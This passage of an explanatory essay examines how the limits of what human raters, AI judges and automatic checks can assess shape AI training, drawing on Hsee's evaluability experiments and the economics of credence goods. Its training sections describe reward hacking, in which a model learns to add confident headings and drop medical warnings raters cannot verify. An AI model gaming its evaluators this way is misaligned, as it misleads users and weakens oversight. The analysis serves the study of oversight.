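# Evaluability in human oversight of AI: what raters can judge, and what training does with the rest

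## How judgements of AI outputs become a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on judgements of their answers. Many of those judgements come from raters, people whose opinions of AI outputs developers use to train or test a model. An answer has many attributes, such as accuracy, length and tone, and raters find some far easier to judge than others. An attribute's evaluability, a term from psychology, is how easily a person can tell whether a given value of it is good or bad without a second option to compare. Training pushes a model towards whatever its judges reward, so the limits of what they can assess may shape the model.

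Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two answers to a medical question. A user who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, has hurt their back and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Answer A has four paragraphs with headings, opens with a sympathetic line, and states firmly that the two drugs are safe together at ordinary doses. Answer B, which is more accurate, is three sentences long. It warns that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys, and it suggests asking a pharmacist first.

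The rater needs no medical training to see that A is longer, better laid out, and warmer and more confident in tone, and that both answers address the question. But the rater can't tell from the answers alone whether B's warning is true. Comparing them helps a little, because B mentions a danger that A leaves out, but a rater who knows nothing about the drugs could just as easily read the warning as needless hedging.

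Six Google contract workers described similar conditions in 2023. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews, they had no specific expertise but assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that workers in one task also received a few AI-generated sentences with their sources, and were warned that the answers might misrepresent the information or add things the evidence did not contain. Instructions for raters of Gemini, Google's later model, once told them to skip any prompt for which they lacked "critical expertise", according to Android Authority.

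Human rating is still in use. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated responses. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. OpenAI's instruction guide describes an excellent response as accurate and helpful, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Any fluent reader can judge the warmth, but whether a rater can judge the accuracy depends on who they are and what the question is.

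### From a choice to a score

If the rater picks A, the training data includes the user's question, the two answers, and which one won, but not the rater's reasons. A rater who ranks four answers supplies six such pairs. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference was. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, but developers still reduced each rating to a plain choice before training on it.

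The winning answer gets the label "chosen", but as Lambert points out, it is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The argument for collecting such data anyway is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. That is plausible for a poem or a clear explanation, but much less so for the drug question, where the rater needs some of the same knowledge to judge the answer as to write it.

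Training requires scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output raters would prefer. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a question and an answer into one number. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

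Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of r_A − r_B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, which Lambert derives in *Lecture 2* as the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a rater who picks A produces a loss of about 0.31, and training barely changes the scores. A rater who picks B produces a loss of about 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model's scores come to match the raters' habits as closely as one number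 per answer allows.

If 73 of 100 raters choose A, working backwards through the formula gives a score gap of ln(73/27), which is about 1. So the score gap measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is for the person with the bad back.

Inattentive raters affect the training signal differently from raters who share a blind spot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors and that employers had dismissed some for letting AI do the work. One contractor, who had trained models for various companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. By the same arithmetic, if a fifth of the choices in the example were coin flips, A's share would fall from 73% to about 68% and the gap from 1 to roughly 0.77,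 so the signal would weaken but still favor A. A blind spot that most raters share sets the direction of the signal, and hiring more raters with the same blind spot only gives the reward model more evidence for the same error.

Lambert treats the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation that worked in early systems and remained in use. Scoring each answer with a single number is a larger simplification. That number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the effects of the annotator's culture and the interface, as Lambert emphasises in *Lecture 8*. The reward model also applies what it has learned to questions that no rater has seen. If long answers with headings won often enough in the training pairs, it will tend to score such answers highly on tax law as well as on painkillers.

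### From a score to a changed model

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The chatbot under training, which the literature calls the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the cycle repeats over many prompts. In the usual form the policy maximises

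average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values. Developers set the penalty's weight, β. They include the penalty because a reward model is trained only on the kind of text raters compared, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's writing drifts away from that.

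Optimisation can turn a moderate preference into a near-certainty. If a starting model writes A-like and B-like answers equally often and the score gap is 1, the policy that best satisfies the objective above writes A-like answers with odds of e^(1/β) to one. At β = 0.5, about 88% of its answers are A-like. At β = 0.1, more than 99.99% are, even though 27 in 100 raters in the example preferred B. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the figures indicate the direction of the pressure more than its size.

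A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for the quality people want. The reward is two steps removed from the safe advice a user needs, because the reward model predicts the rater's choice, and that choice is itself a proxy for safe advice. Reward hacking means raising the reward while moving away from the quality it was supposed to represent. For example, a model's reward might rise as it adds headings and reassurance to every medical answer and drops the warnings that make an answer sound unsure. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because parameter updates that follow the reward are enough to produce it.

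### Rubrics and AI judges

Training signals are the scores or preferences that training pushes a model to increase. Preferences are one kind, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names two others in current use, rubrics and automatic verification.

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an output. For the ibuprofen question it might include "warns about the kidneys" and "suggests asking a pharmacist", with a penalty for "says the combination is always safe". The scorer is normally an AI judge, a language model that assesses outputs in place of a person. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion and the weighted sum of these verdicts is a single reward, which the paper calls a proxy.

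Under this rubric, B beats A. The person who wrote the criterion "warns about the kidneys" had to know about the interaction, but the judge only has to check whether the warning is there. This dependence on the rubric's author is also a weakness, because a dangerous error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the model's score.

Large developers have moved toward using rubrics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that for hard-to-verify tasks the company replaced the conventional reward model with rubric-guided data and used the model under training as the judge, with only a minimal set of human annotations. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as other production models whose makers report using rubric-like criteria, though the documentation is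 often partial.

Fewer people now read each answer, but human judgement still enters through the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts from a set with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a cheaper method than hiring experts for medicine and science. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, based on reference answers, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The expertise in these rubrics comes from the reference answer, so if that answer omits a point, the rubric probably will too.

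People usually test whether an AI judge can be trusted by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is good evidence that an AI judge can replace a human rater but weak evidence that either is right, because a judge that shared the raters' preference for long, confident answers would also agree with them. Huyen also cites Wu and Aji, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words, which is nearly the same choice as the one between A and B. Those models are old, but the choice of judge still matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed produced a meaningfully different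 trained model.

### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can do the scoring. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model with a deterministic function. In the basic form that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a correct answer receives a positive reward and any other answer receives zero. For a mathematics problem, the function may compare the final answer with a known solution. For code, it runs unit tests, small programs that feed the code an input and compare the result with the expected one. Huyen gives the example of a function for the greatest common divisor, which must return 5 for the inputs 15 and 20. For mathematics written in a formal language, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

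These checks have clear advantages over a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time with almost no compute, and that a learned approximation is easier for a policy to exploit than a direct computation. It advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. In practice, developers combine methods. DeepSeek uses test cases and rule-based verifiers for what is easy to verify, and rubrics for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses both code and an AI judge within one rubric. Code checks the criteria with a definite target, and the judge checks those that depend on understanding language. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds code-based scores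 to rubric scores and an overall judgement.

Even here, someone has to decide what to test. A function that returns 5 for 15 and 20 may fail on negative numbers, run slowly, or be too tangled to maintain, and a single test detects none of these problems. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* observes that a reliable check also doesn't settle how much weight correctness should get relative to style or length. For the ibuprofen question, a program could search for the word "kidney" but could not tell whether the advice suits this particular user.

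All three signals therefore have gaps. Whether the judge is a person, a model or a program, a quality it cannot assess has little or no direct effect on the reward. If two answers differ only in something raters cannot assess, their choices will split about evenly and the Bradley-Terry gap between the answers will be near zero. A quality that no rubric criterion covers adds nothing to the rubric score, and a property that no test checks adds nothing to the test result. These qualities can still change during training. Accuracy, for example, might improve as a by-product of training on things that go with it, or it might decline because an accurate answer is often shorter and less certain than a pleasing one.

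## Psychology experiments on evaluability

The rater in the ibuprofen example could see which answer was warmer but could not tell which was safer. Psychologists studied the same difficulty in the 1990s, using second-hand books, CD players and ice cream. Hsee (1996) argued in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* that people often neglect an important attribute because they don't know whether a given value of it is good or bad. In separate evaluation, where a person judges one option alone, the attributes that are easy to judge mostly decide the verdict. In joint evaluation, where a person judges two or more options side by side, the attributes that are hard to judge gain influence because the person can compare their values. If one option is better on a hard attribute and the other on an easy one, people may prefer the second when they judge the options separately and the first when they judge them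 together.

Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a used music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and others saw only one, and all named the most they would pay. Students who saw one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee's paper shows these averages only in a chart. The figures here come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, a 2007 essay that brought the idea to readers concerned with AI.

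Hsee argues that a torn cover looks bad without any comparison, whereas 20,000 entries could be a lot or a little. The $4 gap between the two groups of students who each saw only one dictionary is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The shift in preference between seeing the dictionaries separately and seeing them together was much too large to be due to chance.

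### What a judge needs to know

Reference information is what a judge knows about an attribute's distribution and its average, best and worst values. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, worked out how separate judgements should change as this information grows. They assumed that the judge cares about the attribute and knows whether higher or lower values are better. Their example was an applicant's admissions test score.

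Suppose two applicants score 590 and 610 on a test. A judge who knows only that higher is better can't tell whether either score is good, so both should get the same middling rating, and a graph of rating against score is flat. A judge who also knows the average can tell good scores from bad ones but not how good or bad they are, so the graph is a step at the average. If the average is 600, one applicant looks good and the other bad, but if it is 500, both look good. A judge who knows the best and worst scores can place any score between them, so the graph rises steadily, and more steeply when the range is narrow. A 20-point difference therefore affects ratings more on a test that runs from 550 to 650 than on one that runs from 400 to 800. Real judgements give smoother graphs, because people also use what they know about other tests.

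Hsee and colleagues tested these predictions in their Score Study. They asked 294 students to act as admissions officers and rate Jane, a foreign applicant who had taken a fictional test called the Academic Potential Exam. Each student saw one of four scores, with one of three levels of reference information. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good), were as follows.

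| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without reference information, students' ratings of the best and worst scores differed by 0.71 points, which could be due to chance. When students knew the average, their ratings jumped between 1,200 and 1,300, but they did not reliably distinguish between the two scores below the jump or between the two above it. Students who knew the range rated every score differently, and the gap between their ratings of the best and worst scores grew to 5.26 points. All the students had read that the exam was a good measure of college potential, so they had no reason to think the score unimportant. The ratings near 5 in the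 top row may have been the closest the scale allowed to "don't know", but either way they carry almost no information about the score.

People can also be insensitive to quantity when they are asked to give money to causes they care about. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and others on what people would pay to stop migrating birds dying in oil ponds. Respondents offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each person saw only one number, and few people know how many bird deaths are normal. Hsee and colleagues predicted that the numbers would matter more if the same person saw all three. The survey did not test this, but they point to a 1998 study by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff in which people who valued several quantities were much more sensitive to size than people who valued one.

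Evaluability depends on the judge as well as the attribute. A test score is easy to judge for an admissions officer but not for someone unfamiliar with the test. Understanding what an attribute means isn't enough to judge it. A traveller knows what $50 is but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Attributes with only two values, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy to judge because anyone who sees one value can imagine the other. A proxy can be easier or harder to judge than what it stands for. Hsee and colleagues give the example of cholesterol as a proxy for health. Cholesterol may be easier to judge than health itself for people who know the normal readings, but it will be much harder for people who don't.

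The "Dr. Fox" studies come close to the problem of rating chatbots. Students gave higher teaching ratings to slick lecturers who presented little substance than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Herbert Marsh suggested in 1984, well before Hsee's papers, that students have a frame of reference for expressiveness and clear speech but not for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that students who compared a lecture that covered a lot with one that covered little would give ratings that better reflected the content. That is plausible for the amount of material but much less so for its accuracy, since hearing two lecturers disagree doesn't tell a student which of them is right.

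### Switching the reversal on and off

Another possible explanation for the dictionary result is that people comparing options give more weight to whichever attribute they think is most important, and the number of entries is more important than the cover. To separate the two explanations, Hsee had to change how easy an attribute was to judge without changing its importance.

Hsee asked 112 students to set a salary for a programmer who would work in an invented language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the high scorer $32,700 and the experienced one $26,800. These students also rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale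 from 1 to 4. The clarity ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of KY programs. The attribute they neglected was the one they understood less clearly, though this is only a correlation.

The causal test used CD changers, machines that hold several discs. Hsee offered 202 students one that held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and another that held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Every student was told that less distortion means better sound, and some were also told that most models on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee and colleagues report the average prices.

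| Reference information and presentation | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, seen apart | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen apart | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw one machine offered $44 more for the model with poorer sound when they weren't given the range, but $45 less when they were, so the reversal disappeared. The added sentence made the distortion figure easier to interpret but gave students no reason to think sound quality mattered more, which is strong evidence that evaluability caused the reversal. Students' average rating of how well they understood the distortion figure rose only from 1.98 to 2.53 on the 4-point scale, still well below the roughly 3.2 for disc capacity.

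Hsee also tested whether making an attribute easier to judge could create a reversal. He showed 98 students two televisions with scores for "Clarity" and "Warranty" and told them only that higher was better. One set scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. There was no reversal. The same students then learned that the warranty score was a number of months, and a reversal appeared. In joint evaluation they still offered more for the clearer picture, but in separate evaluation the average offer was now higher for the longer warranty. The gap in separate evaluation was weak on its own (p = 0.12), and every student answered the two versions in the same order, so the test is less clean than the one with CD changers. Still, it raises the possibility that explaining one attribute to judges can increase its influence at the expense of another that remains obscure.

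### When less looks better

In all of these studies the options involved a trade-off, so neither choice was plainly wrong. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed the trade-off. One imaginary seller put 8 ounces of ice cream into a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it. Among 69 students, those who saw only one serving offered $1.66 if it was the 8 ounces and $2.26 if it was the 7 ounces. Those who saw both offered $1.85 for the larger serving and $1.56 for the smaller. It is easier to see that a cup is overflowing than to know what 8 ounces of ice cream is worth. Hsee found the same pattern among 98 other students who saw only life-size drawings, with no measurements.

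Another version used two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. Students who saw only the smaller set offered $32.69, while those who saw only the larger set offered $23.25. Students who saw both offered $32.03 for the larger and $29.70 for the smaller. Hsee notes that the students who saw only one set did not knowingly choose the worse one, because they didn't know another set existed.

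In the third example, which involved gifts, the reference information itself misled people. Students rated a friend who gave them a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, as more generous than a friend who gave them a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500 (5.63 versus 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6). Students used the price ranges in the scenario sensibly, but the ranges showed how expensive each gift was for its type, and the question was about generosity.

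Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the three experiments with 403 participants. The table gives their effect sizes, each of which is a difference between averages divided by the spread in people's answers. The replication used a slightly different effect-size formula for joint evaluation, so the last two rows are only roughly comparable with the originals.

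| Experiment and preference | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf over coat, seen apart | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Smaller ice cream, seen apart | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Smaller dinnerware set, seen apart | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Larger ice cream, seen together | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Larger dinnerware set, seen together | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising result replicated in all three cases. People who saw only the lesser option valued it more than people who saw only the better option valued that one. The expected preference for the better option among people who saw both was weaker, and for dinnerware it was too small to distinguish from zero. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk by one of the replicators, suggests that Hsee's proposed mechanism may lack support.

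The doubt is reasonable, because if comparison makes the number of good pieces easy to judge, people should clearly prefer 31 good pieces to 24. But comparison did have an effect: participants strongly favoured the smaller set when each saw only one, and that preference vanished when they saw both. They may also dislike owning broken crockery, even when it comes with extra cups. The CD changer experiment bears more directly on the mechanism, but it was not among the three that Vonasch and colleagues repeated.

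### Overheads and lives saved

Donors who neglect an attribute because it is hard to judge could save fewer lives. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) defined evaluability bias as a tendency to weight an attribute by how easy it is to judge instead of by how relevant people would consider it on reflection. The researchers described one or both of two imaginary charities to 94 Americans. For every $1,000, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while Charity B spent $50 and saved two. People who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $156 to A or $254 to B. People who saw both said they would give an average of $310 to A and $102 to B.

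A further experiment with 201 people showed that donors could ignore the number of lives saved when they saw only one charity. Two charities had the same 5% overhead, and people who saw only one of them gave similar amounts, $284 if it saved five lives and $316 if it saved two. Donors who saw both gave $358 to the one that saved five lives and $60 to the other. The results were less clear in a version about carbon dioxide. Donors who saw one charity again favoured low overheads, but those who saw both gave only slightly more to the charity that cut 500 tons than to the one that cut 200, and the difference could be due to chance. The team suggested that people may not see much difference between 200 and 500 tons, in which case seeing both charities would have little effect on donations.

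Caviola and colleagues also told one group of donors that a charity with 5% overheads saved "2 lives", and another group that it saved two "out of every 10 who are at risk". Average gifts were $287 in the first group and $224 in the second. The researchers' explanation is that people have a reference point for a ratio because they know it runs from 0 to 100%, which is partly why overheads are so easy to judge. But the fraction of at-risk people a charity saves doesn't show how it compares with other charities for the same money, so, as with the scarf, a figure can become easier to judge without leading to a better judgement.

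Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the main experiment with 250 people in Britain, who could give up to £100. For charities that saved people, donors who saw only one charity gave £79 if it had low overheads and £65 if it had high overheads but saved more lives. Donors who saw both gave £35 to the first and £65 to the second. The reversal was clear overall, but the evidence for the gap in separate evaluation is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.045 implies, because that figure appears to come from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Animal charities showed the same pattern, but neither the separate nor the joint gap was clear on its own.

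These donations were mostly hypothetical, although Spiteri passed 5% of the stated amounts to real charities. The donors also may not have been making a mistake. Caviola and colleagues point out that overheads might be a reasonable guide for someone who can't interpret the figure for lives saved, and that some people may dislike high overheads for their own sake or see them as a sign of waste.

### Neglect and substitution

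Evaluability is easy to confuse with attribute substitution, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. In attribute substitution, a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. For example, a donor may try to work out which charity saves more lives but end up comparing overheads. Low evaluability can affect a donor differently. If a donor deciding how much to give can't interpret "five lives per $1,000" and relies on overheads instead, they have neglected an attribute without mistaking it for another.

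A rater who ignores accuracy because they can't assess it may freely admit that they don't know whether the answer is right, but one who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will report that it is right. Reference information should help with neglect, as it did for the CD changers, but it may help less when raters don't realise that they are judging tone instead of accuracy.

Both can happen in the same judgement, and Caviola and colleagues tried to separate them. If donors use low overheads only as a stand-in for effectiveness, overheads should stop mattering once donors can see how many lives each charity saves. The researchers showed donors a charity that saved five lives next to one that saved two, and varied the overheads of the better one. The better charity received an average of $358 when its overheads were 5%, $294 at 30% and $241 at 90%. Substitution therefore can't be the whole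 explanation of why donors care about overheads.

### A general theory

In 2010 Hsee and Jiao Zhang extended the hypothesis into general evaluability theory, which concerns value sensitivity, or how much people's reactions change when an attribute's value changes. According to the theory, this depends on the evaluation mode (joint or separate), what people know about the attribute, and the attribute's nature, meaning whether people have an inborn sense of which values are good. Everyone can feel that a room is too cold, for example, but people have to learn what counts as a large diamond. Strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another, so a jeweller can judge a single diamond, and a novice can at least say which of two is bigger.

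In *When Is More Better?* (2005), Hsee, Yuval Rottenstreich and Zhixing Xiao argued that people who rely on feeling are less sensitive to quantity than people who calculate. For example, someone who relies on feeling may be moved about as much by the prospect of saving 2,000 birds as by the prospect of saving 200,000.

These experiments don't settle how far the theory applies to AI outputs, partly because the researchers gave participants the important value. Students could see the distortion figure even when they couldn't interpret it, whereas an AI's answer doesn't come with a measure of its accuracy.

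### How comparison misleads

Separate evaluation can hide important differences, but Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that comparison makes small differences look bigger than they will feel to someone who lives with just one of the options. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students rated how happy they would be with each of four sales figures, and others rated only one. Both groups used a scale from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

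| Copies sold | Rated with the other figures | Rated alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Hsee and Zhang had students rate book sales figures, showing some students one figure and others all four. Both groups considered selling nothing bad news. Students who saw one figure were pleased to have sold any books and rated 80 sales almost the same as 240, while students who saw all four expected a gap of more than five points between those figures. Comparison made 80 sales look disappointing. Hsee and Zhang concluded that people overestimate differences of degree but not differences between good and bad. In a parallel study they replaced sales with grades from A to D, which students know well, and the two groups' ratings were nearly the same. This fits the evaluability hypothesis, since people who already know the scale gain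 little from comparison.

The bias can affect choices as well as predictions. Hsee and Zhang offered students in China a choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students did one task without knowing about the alternative, then rated the whole experience from −4 to +4. Those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71, and the larger chocolate gave no more pleasure than the smaller one.

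Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 online participants. The poem book result replicated. The result from the other experiment, which originally compared reading 10 and 25 pleasant or unpleasant words, did not. The new version had participants copy and paste the words, which may have changed the experience. The team did not repeat the chocolate study, and the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists no other replication attempt. There is therefore fairly good evidence that comparison exaggerates imagined differences, but the claim that it leads people to choose worse experiences still rests mainly on Hsee and Zhang's own work.

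*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) concluded that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable. In separate evaluation, people can overlook an attribute that matters. In joint evaluation, they can give too much weight to an attribute that hardly affects anyone's experience, or to a contrast that exists only because of which two options are being compared. Someone who controls the presentation can exploit either weakness. Sellers gain from a side-by-side comparison if their product is better on an attribute that is hard to judge on its own, as Hsee pointed out in 1996, and gain from avoiding the comparison if it is better on one that is easy to judge. Sunstein thinks the right mode depends on the purpose of the judgement.

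In a 1998 paper, Hsee similarly argued that joint evaluation is usually better for finding the objectively better option, while separate evaluation may be better for predicting how satisfied a consumer will be, since most people use one product at a time. Chatbot users also tend to see one answer at a time, so separate ratings might predict their satisfaction well. But unlike a difference in sound quality that nobody notices at home, wrong advice about ibuprofen can hurt a user who was happy with the answer.

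## Theory: why some qualities are hard to judge and what optimisation does to them

Hsee's students could see the important figure, whereas raters of AI outputs often can't see the equivalent information. Putting two options side by side helped the students because it gave them two numbers to compare, but it can't help a rater compare qualities that neither answer shows.

### Unfamiliar, hidden and absent values

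A value is unfamiliar if the rater can see it but doesn't know whether it is good. A program that sorts a customer list in 40 milliseconds may be fast or slow, and a rater who has never timed such a program can't tell which. Likewise, the students in the CD changer experiment couldn't judge the distortion figure until they learned the usual range.

A value is hidden if the rater can't see it but could find it out with extra work. In the ibuprofen example, a pharmacist would know at once whether the kidney warning is true, but it is hidden from a lay rater, who might need twenty minutes with a reference book to check it and have only three. Similarly, a bug that appears only with negative numbers stays hidden until someone runs the code on a negative number.

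A value is absent if no amount of work on the output would reveal it. Some absent values lie in the future, such as whether the user's back gets better or whether another programmer can maintain the code next year. Others concern steps the rater never saw. If a model reports that it searched five databases, a rater who sees only the report can't tell whether the searches took place.

Comparison helps when a rater can see a value but doesn't know whether it is good. If one program takes 40 milliseconds, a second that takes 15 shows that 40 is not the best available. When the rater can't see the value in either answer, comparison can at most suggest where to look. If one answer says two drugs are safe together and the other warns against combining them, at least one is misleading, and the rater knows which claim to check. If both answers make the same mistake, comparing them doesn't give the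 rater that clue.

Practice has much the same limits. Hsee and colleagues note that people who judge options one after another remember the earlier ones, so separate evaluation gradually becomes more like joint evaluation. A rater who has seen the running times of 500 programs has a good idea of what is normal. But reading 500 answers about drugs without checking any of them teaches a rater how such answers usually sound, not how often they are right.

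A proxy may be easier or harder to judge than the thing it stands for, as the cholesterol example showed. It can also replace one difficulty with another. People reading about a CD changer couldn't hear its sound quality, and the distortion figure, also a proxy, gave them a number they could see but that was unfamiliar. A drug-interaction checker that returned "severity 3" would do the same for the ibuprofen question, since the rater would still need to know whether the scale stops at 3 or at 10.

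### Experience goods and credence goods

Economists draw similar distinctions between goods. Nelson (1970) separated search goods, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality buyers discover by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may not learn even after using them. Car repairs are the usual example.

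Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Some use it when buyers can't tell which quality they need, like a driver who doesn't know whether the engine needs an adjustment or replacement. Others use it when quality is hard to judge even after use, as with food sold as organic. Medical advice from a chatbot can be a credence good in both senses. The user with the bad back doesn't know which advice suits their condition, and if nothing goes wrong, they can't tell whether the advice was good or they were lucky.

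Hidden and absent qualities can fall into either class, depending on what the user later finds out. A bug that crashes a program on its first day is an experience quality, because the user soon discovers it. A wrong date in a history essay that nobody ever checks is a credence quality. The difference mostly disappears for raters, because they normally judge an answer before anyone has used it. They can't judge even the qualities a user would discover within a day unless they run a check.

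How a dishonest seller cheats depends on what the buyer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a garage. If customers pay only when the car runs, but can't see the repair, the garage gains most by doing a small repair and billing for a large one. If customers also ask to see the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do. It then has more reason to replace parts that were fine, if big repairs are more profitable than small ones.

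Some evidence suggests that sellers exploit these gaps. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to have one of seven major operations. That comparison could also reflect differences in health or attitudes to surgery. Kerschbamer, Sutter and colleagues ran an experiment in Athens that gives clearer evidence. Undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in groups of three, along the same route at almost the same time. In each group, one passenger seemed local, one said in Greek that they didn't know the city, and one said so in English.

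Drivers took both strangers on longer detours than the local, adding roughly 5% to the distance. But they overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greeks on only 6%. Fares are the same across Greece, so a Greek stranger probably knows them and a foreigner probably doesn't. Each passenger was treated worse on whatever they seemed unable to judge. Even so, drivers charged foreigners correctly on 77% of rides, when only their own honesty stopped them from overcharging. A training algorithm doesn't choose whether to be honest, so the drivers' restraint is a poor guide to how often a trained model would exploit a similar gap.

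### A model with two qualities

A small model makes the effect of training easier to see. Let e be the easy quality of an answer, such as its warmth and layout, and h the hard one, such as the soundness of its medical advice. Suppose the hard quality matters three times as much:

true value = e + 3h

The rater notices only a fraction k of the hard quality, so

score = e + 3kh

A perfect rater has k = 1, and a rater who can't judge the advice at all has k = 0.

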